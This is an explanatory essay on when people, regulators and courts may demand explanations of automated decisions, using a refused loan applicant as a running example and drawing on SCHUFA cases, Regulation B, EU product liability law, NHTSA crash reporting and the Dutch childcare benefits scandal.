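# When society may demand an explanation of an automated decision: harm that has occurred, risk of harm, and the cost of explaining by default

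## What counts as an explanation of an automated decision

Banks, employers, telephone companies and welfare offices use software to make decisions about people, or to produce scores that their staff follow. An explanation of such a decision is an understandable account of how particular facts about a person led to a particular result. Lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers have argued for about a decade over when people may demand one. Explanations take money and effort, because engineers have to build tools to produce them and staff have to check and deliver them, so someone must decide who can demand one and on what grounds.

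Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank asks about her at a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's debts and payments. The bureau's software returns a low score, and the bank turns her down. She is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an automated system to make or support the decision. Her case raises the questions of what anyone could tell her about the refusal, whether the bank or the bureau should tell her, and whether she could have learned any of it before she applied.

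Something very close to this happened in Germany, and the dispute went as far as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and wanted some of it erased as incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms. It would not reveal the factors behind the score or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and it added that the lenders made the actual decisions. But lenders generally don't have the factors and weights. OQ could go to a bank that did not know how the score arose, or to a bureau that knew and disclaimed the decision. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as a decision wherever a lender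 draws strongly on it. (The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse in almost all cases.)

The information SCHUFA must give people is still changing. In March 2026 it announced a score that uses 12 criteria instead of about 100, so that consumers could retrace the calculation. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that journalists found other models alongside it, including a separate one for mortgages. In October Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing on how fully SCHUFA must explain its scoring (n-tv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). Since 20 November SCHUFA has had to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf, *Schufa*, 2026). That is some of what OQ wanted when she complained to the regulator in 2018. Whether it explains a refusal depends on what counts as an explanation.

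### Three questions about one refusal

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a description, interpretable by humans, of how a decision-maker took a particular set of inputs and reached a particular conclusion. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which almost any clarifying remark counts, including a bank's general account of how it makes loans. The description should also let an observer work out how far a given input determined or influenced the output. To meet this requirement, it must answer at least one of three questions.

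To tell the questions apart more easily, suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores below 600, and our applicant scores 570. She lost 25 points for each of two missed card payments and 20 points for having lived only eight months at her address.

*What were the main factors?* The missed payments lowered her score by 50 points, and the address lowered it by 20. A list like this, ideally in order of weight, lets someone check whether the decision used the factors that ought to count and whether it used any that must not, such as race.

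*Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?* She would have scored 620 and got the loan if she had missed no payments. A longer stay at her address would have raised her score only to 590, and the bank would still have refused. So her short stay there counted against her but did not change the outcome, which she could not have known from an unweighted list of factors. A counterfactual explanation like this states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. It also helps her plan. If the bank tells her that her income was the deciding factor and her income then rises, she can reasonably expect a different answer next time.

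*Why did two similar cases come out differently?* A colleague of the applicant has the same income and the same two missed payments, but scores 605 and gets the loan. The colleague has held her bank account for fifteen years and the applicant has held hers for two, and the bureau gives 35 points for that. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think a bank may properly treat a factor such as income as decisive. But a bank would undermine trust if it relied heavily on income for one applicant and lightly for another who was nearly identical.

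None of these answers requires the bureau to publish its code, just as nobody asks a human loan officer to trace the signals in their brain. A tester can find out whether race affected a refusal by rerunning the application with only the race changed and comparing the results, without access to the system's inner workings.

Publishing the inner workings might not help the applicant much. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought she should get a list of scores produced by the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers, so that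 she could check what she was told. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests answering the counterfactual question by telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

The expert had a point, though. Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that certain socio-demographic data carried equal weight, and the information it gave her, including her score, showed very good credit standing. Yet the actual assessment treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. A short, clear explanation can still be wrong. Its faithfulness is how closely it matches what the system actually did, and a customer has little way of judging that from a letter, even if she can judge whether the letter is clear.

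### The system and the decision, before and after

Much of what a bureau could tell our applicant would explain its scoring system but little about her own case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, distinguish how a system works from the reasons for a specific decision, and information given before a decision from information given afterwards. They use the example of a credit score. Before she applies, the provider can tell her what types of data it considers, what the score is for, and that lenders may use it to set her interest rate. It cannot give reasons for a refusal that has not happened yet. After the decision, it can also tell her her score, the data it considered in her case and how much weight it gave each item.

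Wachter and colleagues allow for an exception when the model is simple and the provider discloses all of it, since a person could then in principle predict her own result. In the invented points scheme, for example, the applicant could use the full table to add up her 570 points before she applied.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, think that explaining a system also explains its individual decisions, and not only when the model is simple. A trained model is generally deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output, and it has no special rules for special cases. A complete account of the system, together with the applicant's data, therefore explains her case too. This seems right, but neither side of the dispute believes that European law requires a complete account, and a partial one no longer settles her case. A list of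 the model's features without their weights might help her spot a wrong entry in her file, but Selbst and Powles themselves say that it is not much of an explanation. Averages across applicants don't help much either, because the deciding factor varies from person to person. One application may fail because of payment history and the next because of low income.

The word "explanation" is therefore best kept for the account of a single decision, and "description of the system" for the general account. Legislation can require elements of both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which lets people obtain an account of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision from the deployer of certain high-risk systems.

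Selbst and Powles would rather judge any such information by what it enables the person to do, for instance to tell whether she has a discrimination claim. Her recourse is what she can do with an explanation, such as appeal, claim compensation or change a later application. An awkward consequence of this test is that the same explanation may be adequate for an applicant who wants to try again in a year but useless to one who wants to sue.

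### Motives, causes and justifications

People who ask "Why did the bank refuse me?" can also want different kinds of explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh distinguishes three in *The Right to Explanation*.

An intentional explanation gives the reasons someone actually acted on. For example, the bank's credit committee may have raised the pass mark from 550 to 600 because it wanted fewer defaults. Scoring software has no motives in the everyday sense, so an intentional explanation of an automated refusal has to be about the people who chose and set up the system.

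A causal explanation identifies what led to the decision. For example, a bank's system might refuse a woman a loan because two missed payments lowered her credit score below the required 600. A cause need not be anyone's reason for the decision. If a faulty data transfer had deleted her income from the file, that fault would explain the refusal, even though nobody at the bank meant to refuse her because of it.

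A normative explanation gives the reasons for the decision. The bank might argue that people who have recently missed card payments default more often, and that it should not lend to people who are unlikely to repay. The applicant can dispute these reasons even if the arithmetic is correct.

The three questions from Doshi-Velez and colleagues are all about causes, and a person can get true answers to them and still not know what to object to. Vredenburgh gives the example of employers who use credit scores to judge trustworthiness. A candidate who learns that her credit score cost her the job knows the cause. She probably doesn't know what the employer took the score to indicate, or that it is doubtful whether the score indicates that. Our applicant is in the same position, since she knows that her recent move counted 20 points against her but not why moving house should count against anyone.

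Vredenburgh also wants causal explanations, but of an unusual kind that generalises about what people need to do to get a result instead of tracing how one decision was made. Under the narrower definition, these would be closer to a description of the system. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects the cost of explaining, because a lender can write a general statement once but has to work from each applicant's data to explain individual refusals.

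### Refusal, harm and risk

An adverse decision goes against the decision subject, whether or not it is mistaken. The bank's refusal of our applicant is adverse even if both missed payments were hers, the scoring is sound and the bank applied it correctly. In that case the bank has not wronged her. If another lender offers her the same loan on the same terms the next morning, she may not have lost anything either.

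Realised harm is a loss or wrong that has already happened to someone because of a decision. Losses and wrongs can come apart. Suppose the refusal costs her the deposit on a flat. That is a loss, and so a realised harm, even if the bank did everything properly. Now suppose the two missed payments belong to another woman with the same name. The bank has refused someone who should have scored 620, and that is a wrong even if she finds the money elsewhere. (If only one of the payments were a mix-up, her correct score would be 595. The file would contain an error and the refusal would stand.)

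She might never find out about the mix-up, because all she has is a letter, which can look the same whether the file is right or wrong. Kyle Behm's case, which Vredenburgh discusses, shows how much finding out can depend on luck. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for a number of low-skill service jobs that all involved personality tests, and he got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and complained to the federal agency that polices it. The score was evidence but did not explain anything, and Vredenburgh argues that most people with the same evidence, but without a lawyer for a father, would have let it go. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that certain kinds of discrimination appear only in aggregate, for instance when a lender approves more men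 than women with other factors held equal.

A credible risk is a chance of harm supported by evidence that others can check. If an audit found that the bureau regularly merges the files of people who share a name, everyone with a common name would face a credible risk, including our applicant, even before she applied. A perceived risk is a chance of harm that someone believes in, whether or not evidence supports it. Because two friends on her street were also refused, she may be convinced that the bank marks down her neighbourhood. She could be right, but however strongly she believes it, the risk is credible only if others can check the evidence.

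### Who asks

The decision subject can demand an explanation, but so can regulators and courts, and they may be entitled to see more. OQ took her complaint to the data protection regulator in Hesse, which rejected it, and then to a court. European regulators can obtain all the information they need for their work. When a company claims trade secrecy, the CJEU requires it to give the disputed material to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much of it the person may see, so a regulator might examine the formula while the applicant receives only a paragraph of explanation.

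The public also has an interest, usually in the system more than in any one refusal. Reporters at the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found SCHUFA's additional models. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe a similar distinction in American administrative law: an agency must explain a new policy publicly, but courts presume that its individual decisions are correct unless there is evidence against them.

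The bank turns down many people, so it can fairly ask why it should explain this refusal, whoever wants the explanation. A trigger is a fact that must hold before anyone can require an explanation. Some people would require a harm that has already happened. Others would accept a credible risk of harm, or even a perceived risk. Still others hold that powerful institutions owe explanations to the people subject to them without any trigger. Given the burden of producing explanations, which trigger, if any, should our applicant have to show before the bank must explain its refusal?

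## Three conditions under which people expect an explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues look for an answer in what people already expect of one another. They argue that society treats a decision-maker as obliged to explain, whether morally, socially or legally, when three conditions hold:

- The decision has affected someone other than the person who made it.
- It would be of use to know whether the decision was a mistake.
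- There is some reason to believe that an error has occurred or will occur.

An investor who loses her own money doesn't have to explain her strategy to anyone. If she loses a client's money, the client may well be entitled to an explanation, even if her reasoning was the same, because the client bears the loss.

A gambler who wins at roulette also affects someone else, since the casino has to pay. But explaining why the gambler chose a number would take effort and change nothing. The casino cannot recover the money, and it would learn nothing from the gambler's reasons because the situation will not repeat itself. In law, an explanation usually serves to assign blame and compensate someone for a past injury, though Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that it can also improve later decisions.

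Our loan applicant meets both of these conditions. The refusal affects her, and if it was a mistake, she could get her file corrected and apply again. But she may have no reason to think that the bank or the bureau got anything wrong.

### Grounds for suspicion

Such a reason can come from the inputs to a decision, from its outcome, or from the position of whoever makes it.

An input may be irrelevant, as when a surgeon refuses to operate because of the phase of the moon. It may be forbidden, as race and gender are in American decisions about jobs and housing, and access to a proxy for race is suspicious too. Or a relevant input may be missing. If a lender rejects a loan applicant without checking her credit report, she can reasonably suspect that it decided on incomplete information.

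Sometimes an outcome is suspicious on its own, as when an autonomous car suddenly swerves off an empty road. More often, suspicion comes from a comparison, when two similar people get different decisions or two very different people get the same one. Our applicant has a reason to ask for an explanation because her similar colleague got the loan, even though the reason turns out to be innocent (the colleague has had a bank account for longer).

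People may expect an explanation when they distrust the decision-maker's integrity, even if nothing about the decision looks odd. Company directors can profit from their decisions at their shareholders' expense, so society may want a board to explain its decisions publicly and in advance. A bank would be in a similar position if it also owned a firm that sold more expensive loans to the people it refused. Doshi-Velez and colleagues have in mind a decision-maker with the ability or incentive to gain by doing harm. Outsiders can often check that, which makes it harder to stretch the condition to any bank that someone claims to distrust.

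All of these are grounds for suspecting an error, but an error is not the same as a harm. If the right to an explanation depends on error, someone who lost the deposit on a flat because of a correct refusal can be denied one. Someone else can get an explanation even though the error did not harm her, because her corrected score would still be too low.

### Degrees of harm and suspicion

The conditions are matters of degree, and none is decisive alone. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would accept weaker evidence of a mistake when a decision has caused a serious injury that someone could clearly remedy, and would allow a demand for an explanation over a fairly minor harm when the evidence is strong. A woman who lost a house purchase because she was refused credit might need only a hint that her file is wrong, but if she was refused a store card, she might need to show that the bureau had recorded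 someone else's date of birth. They don't quantify this trade-off, so two reasonable people could disagree about the same refusal.

Severity is also hard to measure one decision at a time. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) point out in *Algorithmic decision-making* that low-stakes decisions can form a high-stakes pattern. Being refused one store card is a nuisance. But if every shop and telephone company in town relies on the same credit bureau, one mistaken score can shut a person out of most credit, even though each refusal alone would give little reason to demand an explanation.

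The public seems to care more about explanations when more is at stake. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) asked 170 Americans to rate how important it was for AI to be explainable in twenty uses. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median answer was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. In a later experiment, they varied the stakes separately from the scarcity of what the system was allocating, such as vaccines or standby seats on a flight. Higher stakes and greater scarcity each raised the ratings independently.

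The same survey fits the requirement of suspicion less well. It asked how important it was for a system to be explainable "even if it performs accurately", and the overall median was still 4. Many people apparently want explanations to be available even when they have no particular reason to suspect a mistake. But wanting a system to be explainable is weaker than demanding an explanation of one decision, and participants gave up nothing by rating explainability as important. When they had to choose, they favored accuracy over explainability, especially where stakes were high and resources scarce, which is also where they had valued explainability most.

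Under the wording "has occurred or will occur", either harm or the risk of harm can trigger a demand for an explanation. If an audit has found that the bureau mixes up people who share a name, a woman with a common name who was refused last week has reason to ask for an explanation, because an error may well have occurred. Her namesake who plans to apply next week also has reason to ask, because an error may well occur in her case.

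The namesake's case fits the rest of the test less well, because someone must already have acted on a decision in a way that affected another person, and the bank has not yet decided anything about her. She could still point to people who have already lost loans because their files were merged, since explaining their cases might prevent the same thing happening to her. A demand based on risk is therefore easier to make against a system already in use. The wording does little to support a demand about a system that nobody has used yet, although the example of company boards suggests that Doshi-Velez and colleagues did not mean to rule out explanations in advance.

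### American law

Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare their conditions with US law, and at first the two match well. To have standing to bring a case, a person must have suffered an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. This corresponds to the requirements that the decision affected someone else and that knowing about an error would be useful. The requirement of suspicion corresponds to the burden of production, under which the person who complains must allege some mistake or wrongdoing before the other side has to explain anything. In many civil cases, the plaintiff presents evidence of a bad decision, and the defendant must then give an innocent explanation or concede the error.

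The practice is much less consistent in its details. When a badly designed product injures someone, American law holds the manufacturer strictly liable, which means it must pay whether or not it was careless. The court can compensate the injured person, but how the engineers arrived at the design does not affect what the manufacturer owes.

A judge must give reasons for a criminal sentence, so that the defendant can detect and challenge any error, but can rule on a request for a hearing with little or no explanation. Nobody can compel a jury to say why it believed a certain witness, however much its verdict affects the parties. One defence of this rule is that jurors who had to explain themselves might favour popular verdicts over legally correct ones. Another is that challenges to their reasoning would slow the courts and weaken public confidence in trials.

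The three conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for a legal duty to explain. A defendant gets an explanation of her sentence even if she suspects nothing, while someone who loses before a jury gets none even if she suspects a great deal. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that the law varies a great deal and attribute some of the variation to historical accident. Norms also change. Before 1969, American couples who wanted a divorce had to show that one of them had committed adultery, desertion or some other wrong, but every state now lets them divorce without giving a specific reason. It seems best to treat the conditions as considerations that people weigh, not as a rule that would settle our applicant's case.

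### Evidence that the applicant cannot see

One objection to requiring suspicion is that a person may need an explanation before she can suspect anything. Our applicant cannot see what went into her score, who else applied, or how they fared. If her colleague had not mentioned the loan, she would have had nobody to compare herself with. Kyle Behm also learned of his "red" score only by luck.

Waiting may not reveal whether a decision was right either. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, separates outputs that people can verify independently from those they can't. If software labels a mole cancerous, a biopsy will show whether it was right. But if software calls someone a "good candidate" for a job, no equivalent test exists. Even if the candidate does well, the employer may have passed over a better one. Loan refusals have a similar problem, because the bank never finds out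 whether the applicant would have repaid.

Suspicious inputs raise a different problem. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that AI systems can easily work out someone's age, gender or social and economic status from shopping data. A bureau with enough data will therefore nearly always hold a proxy for something it is forbidden to use. If holding a proxy is enough for suspicion, almost every applicant can demand an explanation. Otherwise, an applicant has to show that the system actually used the proxy, which is what she wanted the explanation for.

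In most American discrimination cases, the person complaining needs some evidence of intentional bias. But in disputes over jury selection, employment and housing, statistics can be enough to require an explanation if they show that a process disproportionately excludes one race or gender. A regulator or campaign group may be able to collect those figures even if a single applicant cannot. In court, judges can also draw conclusions against a party that could have provided missing information.

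None of this helps much if someone has a one-off error in her file, such as another woman's missed payments. The error will not show up in statistics about groups, and she is unlikely to go to court if she suspects nothing. Criminal sentencing is a better precedent for her, because the judge gives reasons first and the defendant then looks for mistakes. The trade-off between severity and suspicion could lead to the same result for loans, since she might need almost no suspicion if the refusal is serious enough.

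### Explanations for planning

Now suppose both missed payments are our applicant's own, and she knows it. She does not think anyone has made a mistake, but an explanation would still be useful to her. She wants to know whether a year of paying on time would get her the loan, or whether she also needs to stay at the same address.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues could reply that they allow for this, since they accept that an explanation can be useful if it improves future decisions. If those include the applicant's own decisions, an explanation would be useful in the required sense. But she still has no reason to suspect an error, so broadening the usefulness condition would not be enough to justify an explanation. The planning objection is therefore an objection to requiring suspicion at least as much as to requiring usefulness.

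Explanations also have uses that do not depend on error. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* lists several from the philosophical literature, including autonomy, legitimacy and shared decision-making. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, are more sceptical about one of them, self-advocacy, which is roughly a person's ability to stand up for her own interests. They argue that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to what they call "thick" explanation, because requiring such explanations would systematically make decisions worse. Where people are owed them anyway, they think the grounds are legality, fairness and trust. Their argument is a serious objection to a duty to give full reasons. It is less clear that a bank would make worse decisions if it had to tell our applicant that she would have got the loan without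 the missed payments.

### The human standard

Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend holding AI, for now, to the same standard as humans, so that an AI system should be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a human to explain it. A bank could not then escape a duty to explain by replacing its loan officers with software, and developers would not have to spend money on explanations that the law does not require. An essay on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional law, defends the existing human standard for public agencies, arguing that the agency then stays fully responsible for a decision, however it was produced, and that people can question the decision in ordinary language.

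This standard may be stricter than it looks, because humans often fall short of it. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people expect more transparency from automated decisions than humans could provide. Someone who judges whether a borrower will repay may rely on hunches and first impressions, and may later give reasons that did not drive the decision. Nobody asks people to explain the inner workings of their minds, so Zerilli and colleagues see little point in asking for the inner workings of a neural network. They would generally accept the sort of reasons people give one another, such as which factors counted and how much. In their view, the standard should depend on the stakes and not on whether a human or a machine decides.

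Even reasons of that sort can be hard to provide. Doshi-Velez and colleagues expect explanations of AI decisions to be faithful, yet they say humans are notoriously inaccurate when giving reasons after the event. A credit bureau that reported the true factors behind a score would already be giving more accurate reasons than many loan officers do.

People may not notice how little they know about human decisions. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked online participants how well they understood the way a judge or an algorithm assesses a defendant's risk of reoffending. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 5.35 for the judge and 3.96 for the algorithm. Among other participants, who had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding, the averages were 3.22 and 3.03. The results for recruiters and radiologists were similar. Further experiments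 suggested that people partly imagine how they would decide themselves and assume that another human does the same. This undermines the argument that we should be stricter with machines because we understand human decisions better. The human standard may still be too low, since someone who discovers how little they understand about judges might reasonably want more from them.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, think that human-style reasons are not enough to explain some failures. In 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, crashed and killed 189 people. The software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. A human-style reason would be that the system "believed" the plane was going up, but this leaves out the design fault that allowed a single bad sensor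 to cause a disaster. Engineers can inspect and change the design of software much more easily than anyone can rewire a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control gives people more responsibility for what the software does. They add that some neural networks combine their inputs into features that match no human concept, so an explanation in familiar terms may not accurately describe how those networks work.

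Likewise, if a faulty data transfer had deleted our applicant's income, "insufficient income" would be the kind of reason a person might give for refusing her, but it would hide the error.

Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that AI's opacity is more dangerous than people's, even if AI is just as transparent. Human minds evolved slowly and have much in common, so people know roughly how other people go wrong. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. They may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect, or follow their instructions in a disastrous way that no human would choose. Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

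That conclusion does not require a separate test for machines, because the three conditions already allow for it. If an unfamiliar system is more likely to go wrong in ways that outsiders cannot foresee, there is more reason to believe that an error will occur. Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe something similar in medicine, where newly graduated doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues but more experienced doctors do not. A bureau that has used the same simple points scheme for years, with regular outside checks, might owe our applicant no more explanation than a human loan officer would. If it replaced the scheme with a neural network last month, she would have a stronger case for an explanation, at least until there was evidence of how often the new system makes mistakes.

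## Demands made after harm has occurred

If people may demand an explanation only after harm has occurred, our loan applicant must wait until she has lost something because of the refusal, such as the deposit on a flat. There are good reasons to make her wait. Once there is a loss to make good, an explanation might lead to compensation or a corrected file. It is also clear who is entitled to an explanation, and the bank doesn't have to explain the many decisions that harmed nobody.

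An explanation is also easier to give after harm has occurred, because an investigator can ask about a specific decision. Before then, the bank can only guess what applicants will want to know. A bank that expects to have to explain its worst decisions also has a reason to avoid them, but the strength of that reason depends on how likely someone is to notice the harm and complain.

Few laws require people to prove harm before they can demand an explanation. Lawmakers usually tie the right to an event that is easier to recognise, such as a refusal, an injury or a crash, and their choice of event largely determines who gets an explanation.

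### A refusal of credit

In the United States, a person who is refused credit is entitled to the lender's reasons without having to show an error, a loss or any ground for suspicion. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, anyone against whom a lender takes "adverse action", such as refusing credit, is entitled to reasons.

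The bank has 30 days from her completed application to tell her its decision. It must either give her its specific reasons in writing or tell her that she can ask for them. If she asks within 60 days, it has 30 days to answer. The bank can therefore choose between explanation by default and explanation on request. (A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all of this orally.)

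The bank must give her the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. It cannot just say that she failed to reach the pass mark or did not meet its internal standards. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the bank actually scored. The bank cannot leave out a principal factor because its link with repayment looks odd. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying that her residence was too short.

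The commentary also lets lenders choose their reasons by different methods, which can produce different letters. One method compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and another compares her with all applicants. Suppose people who just pass lose 20 points on average for missed payments, lose 5 for a recent move and gain 25 for a long-held bank account. Our applicant lost 50 for missed payments and 20 for a recent move, and gained nothing for her bank account, so she is behind them by 30, 15 and 25 points. Among all applicants, the averages might be 15 lost, 4 lost and 12 gained, which would put her 35, 16 and 12 points behind.

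A bank that gives a rejected loan applicant two reasons would name her payments and her bank account if it compared her with applicants who narrowly passed, and her payments and her time at her address if it compared her with all applicants. Either notice would be accurate, even though living longer at her address would not have got her the loan. The notice gives her some of the main factors but no counterfactual explanation, so she could stay there another year in the mistaken belief that it would help her get the loan.

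American lenders are less able than OQ's bank to leave the explanation to the credit bureau. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles the applicant to her score and generally up to four key factors behind it. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender that passes on those factors must still give the reasons for its refusal.

Some people with a real complaint are not entitled to reasons. If a bank offers an applicant a smaller loan than she requested and she accepts it, Regulation B does not require the bank to explain why it refused the larger one. An error in her file may still have harmed her as much as it would have if the bank had refused her any loan.

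The CFPB used to give lenders more guidance on software. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* addressed complex algorithms, and a later circular (CFPB, 2024) addressed vague reasons for lenders' decisions. In the later one, the CFPB warned that if an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague a reason. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would likewise have to be more specific than "purchasing history".

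The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* reports that the agency revoked nearly 70 guidance documents that month, including these two, and has also dropped most of its enforcement actions.

Lenders still have this duty, because the circulars only interpreted it. Regulation B makes no exception for complicated models, so a lender cannot lawfully send a vague letter even if it cannot work out which factors its model scored. But lenders no longer have an official view of how specific they must be, and they are under somewhat less pressure to give borrowers specific reasons.

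The notices may also be less useful for fighting discrimination. Since 21 July 2026, Regulation B has not treated a neutral practice as discriminatory merely because it harms one group more than others. Fair housing organisations sued in May to block the change. A woman who learns from her letter that the bank deliberately used a proxy for race still has a claim under the federal rule, but her claim is weaker if the bank used a factor without intending to discriminate and it happens to exclude most people like her.

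### An injury from a defective product

European product law covers a narrower and more serious set of harms. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. A person can claim for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of private data. The preamble excludes claims based only on economic loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination. Our applicant's lost deposit is an economic loss, so she would have to rely on data protection law or the AI Act instead.

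Suppose a heating controller that runs on machine-learning software starts a fire in a woman's kitchen, and she sues the manufacturer. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, perhaps a fire officer's report that the fire began at the controller, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.

The evidence a manufacturer discloses might be sensor logs and test results, which would mean little to the claimant. So the court can also order the manufacturer to present it in an easily understandable form, if the effort is proportionate. The manufacturer may even have to create new documents by compiling or sorting what it has. Judges can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees a document or attends a hearing.

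The court presumes that the controller was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, or if the claimant shows an obvious malfunction or a breach of mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage. The lack of a legally required log could count as such a breach. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that nobody yet knows whether national courts will apply the presumption to any technical lapse in disclosure or only when key information is missing.

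The claimant may get everything she asked for and still be unable to show what the software did. If the technical complexity of the case makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the fire, and the court presumes the rest. She does not have to explain how the AI system works, or how its workings make her case hard to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

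This goes further than the American burden of production. She might win compensation without finding out why the controller overheated, but the manufacturer has a strong incentive to find out, since a good explanation may be its only defence. That is probably better for her than a right to an explanation if she mainly wants her kitchen repaired, but it helps less if she wants to know whether the same controller is safe in her mother's house.

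These rules will cover only products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so for years many people hurt by software will not benefit from the new ones. The original text set the date one day later, until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives the uncorrected date.

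The *EU AI Liability Directive*, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, might have helped our loan applicant. It was meant to ease the burden of proof for people who claim that someone's fault led an AI system to cause them damage, and it covered more than injuries and damaged property. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault, and a wrongly refused borrower may have to prove what happened inside a system she cannot inspect.

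### Crashes and the regulator

A cyclist knocked down by a car may never learn that software was driving. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads, whether or not a victim asks. TheReporting requirement applies if the automated system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

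A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag went off. For self-driving cars, but not driver-assistance systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle was towed away. The company must report less serious crashes of self-driving cars monthly, generally when the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The five days start when the company hears of the crash, even from an unverified news story or lawsuit, so it can't delay reporting by investigating first. Late or untruthful reports can cost it up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

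The reports describe the vehicle, the road, what the vehicle hit and what happened before and after the crash. They usually contain too little detail to count as explanations. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company must pass on new information it receives but need not look for more. A company can also ask NHTSA to withhold from the public three items that an outsider would want when trying to work out why a car crashed: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of the crash.

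NHTSA uses the reports mainly to decide where to investigate, and it can demand a fuller account or a recall if it finds a safety defect. It seems sensible for the regulator to do this, since an injured cyclist is badly placed to question a car company's engineers. But the reports are a poor basis for comparing companies, because companies need not reveal how many cars they run or how far those cars drive. Makers of driver-assistance systems may never hear of a crash unless the owner tells them. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, criticised the 2025 order for no longer requiring a report when a car using one of these systems is towed away after a crash, unless the crash also meets one of the more serious conditions.

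A crash is also an imperfect stand-in for harm. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that the agency gave developers until the end of July to present solutions after driverless vehicles had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. A patient in a delayed ambulance can die even if there was no crash. NHTSA can investigate such incidents under its wider powers, but the order doesn't require anyone to report them unless there was a crash.

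### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused parents of fraud and demanded back the money they had received for childcare, often tens of thousands of euros. Many lost jobs, homes or relationships while they tried to pay, and still got no explanation. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the authority had used a risk model since 2013 to select claims for checking, and how the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. An official then reviewed the selected claims by hand but could not see why the model had marked them as risky, and the parents knew even less than the official did.

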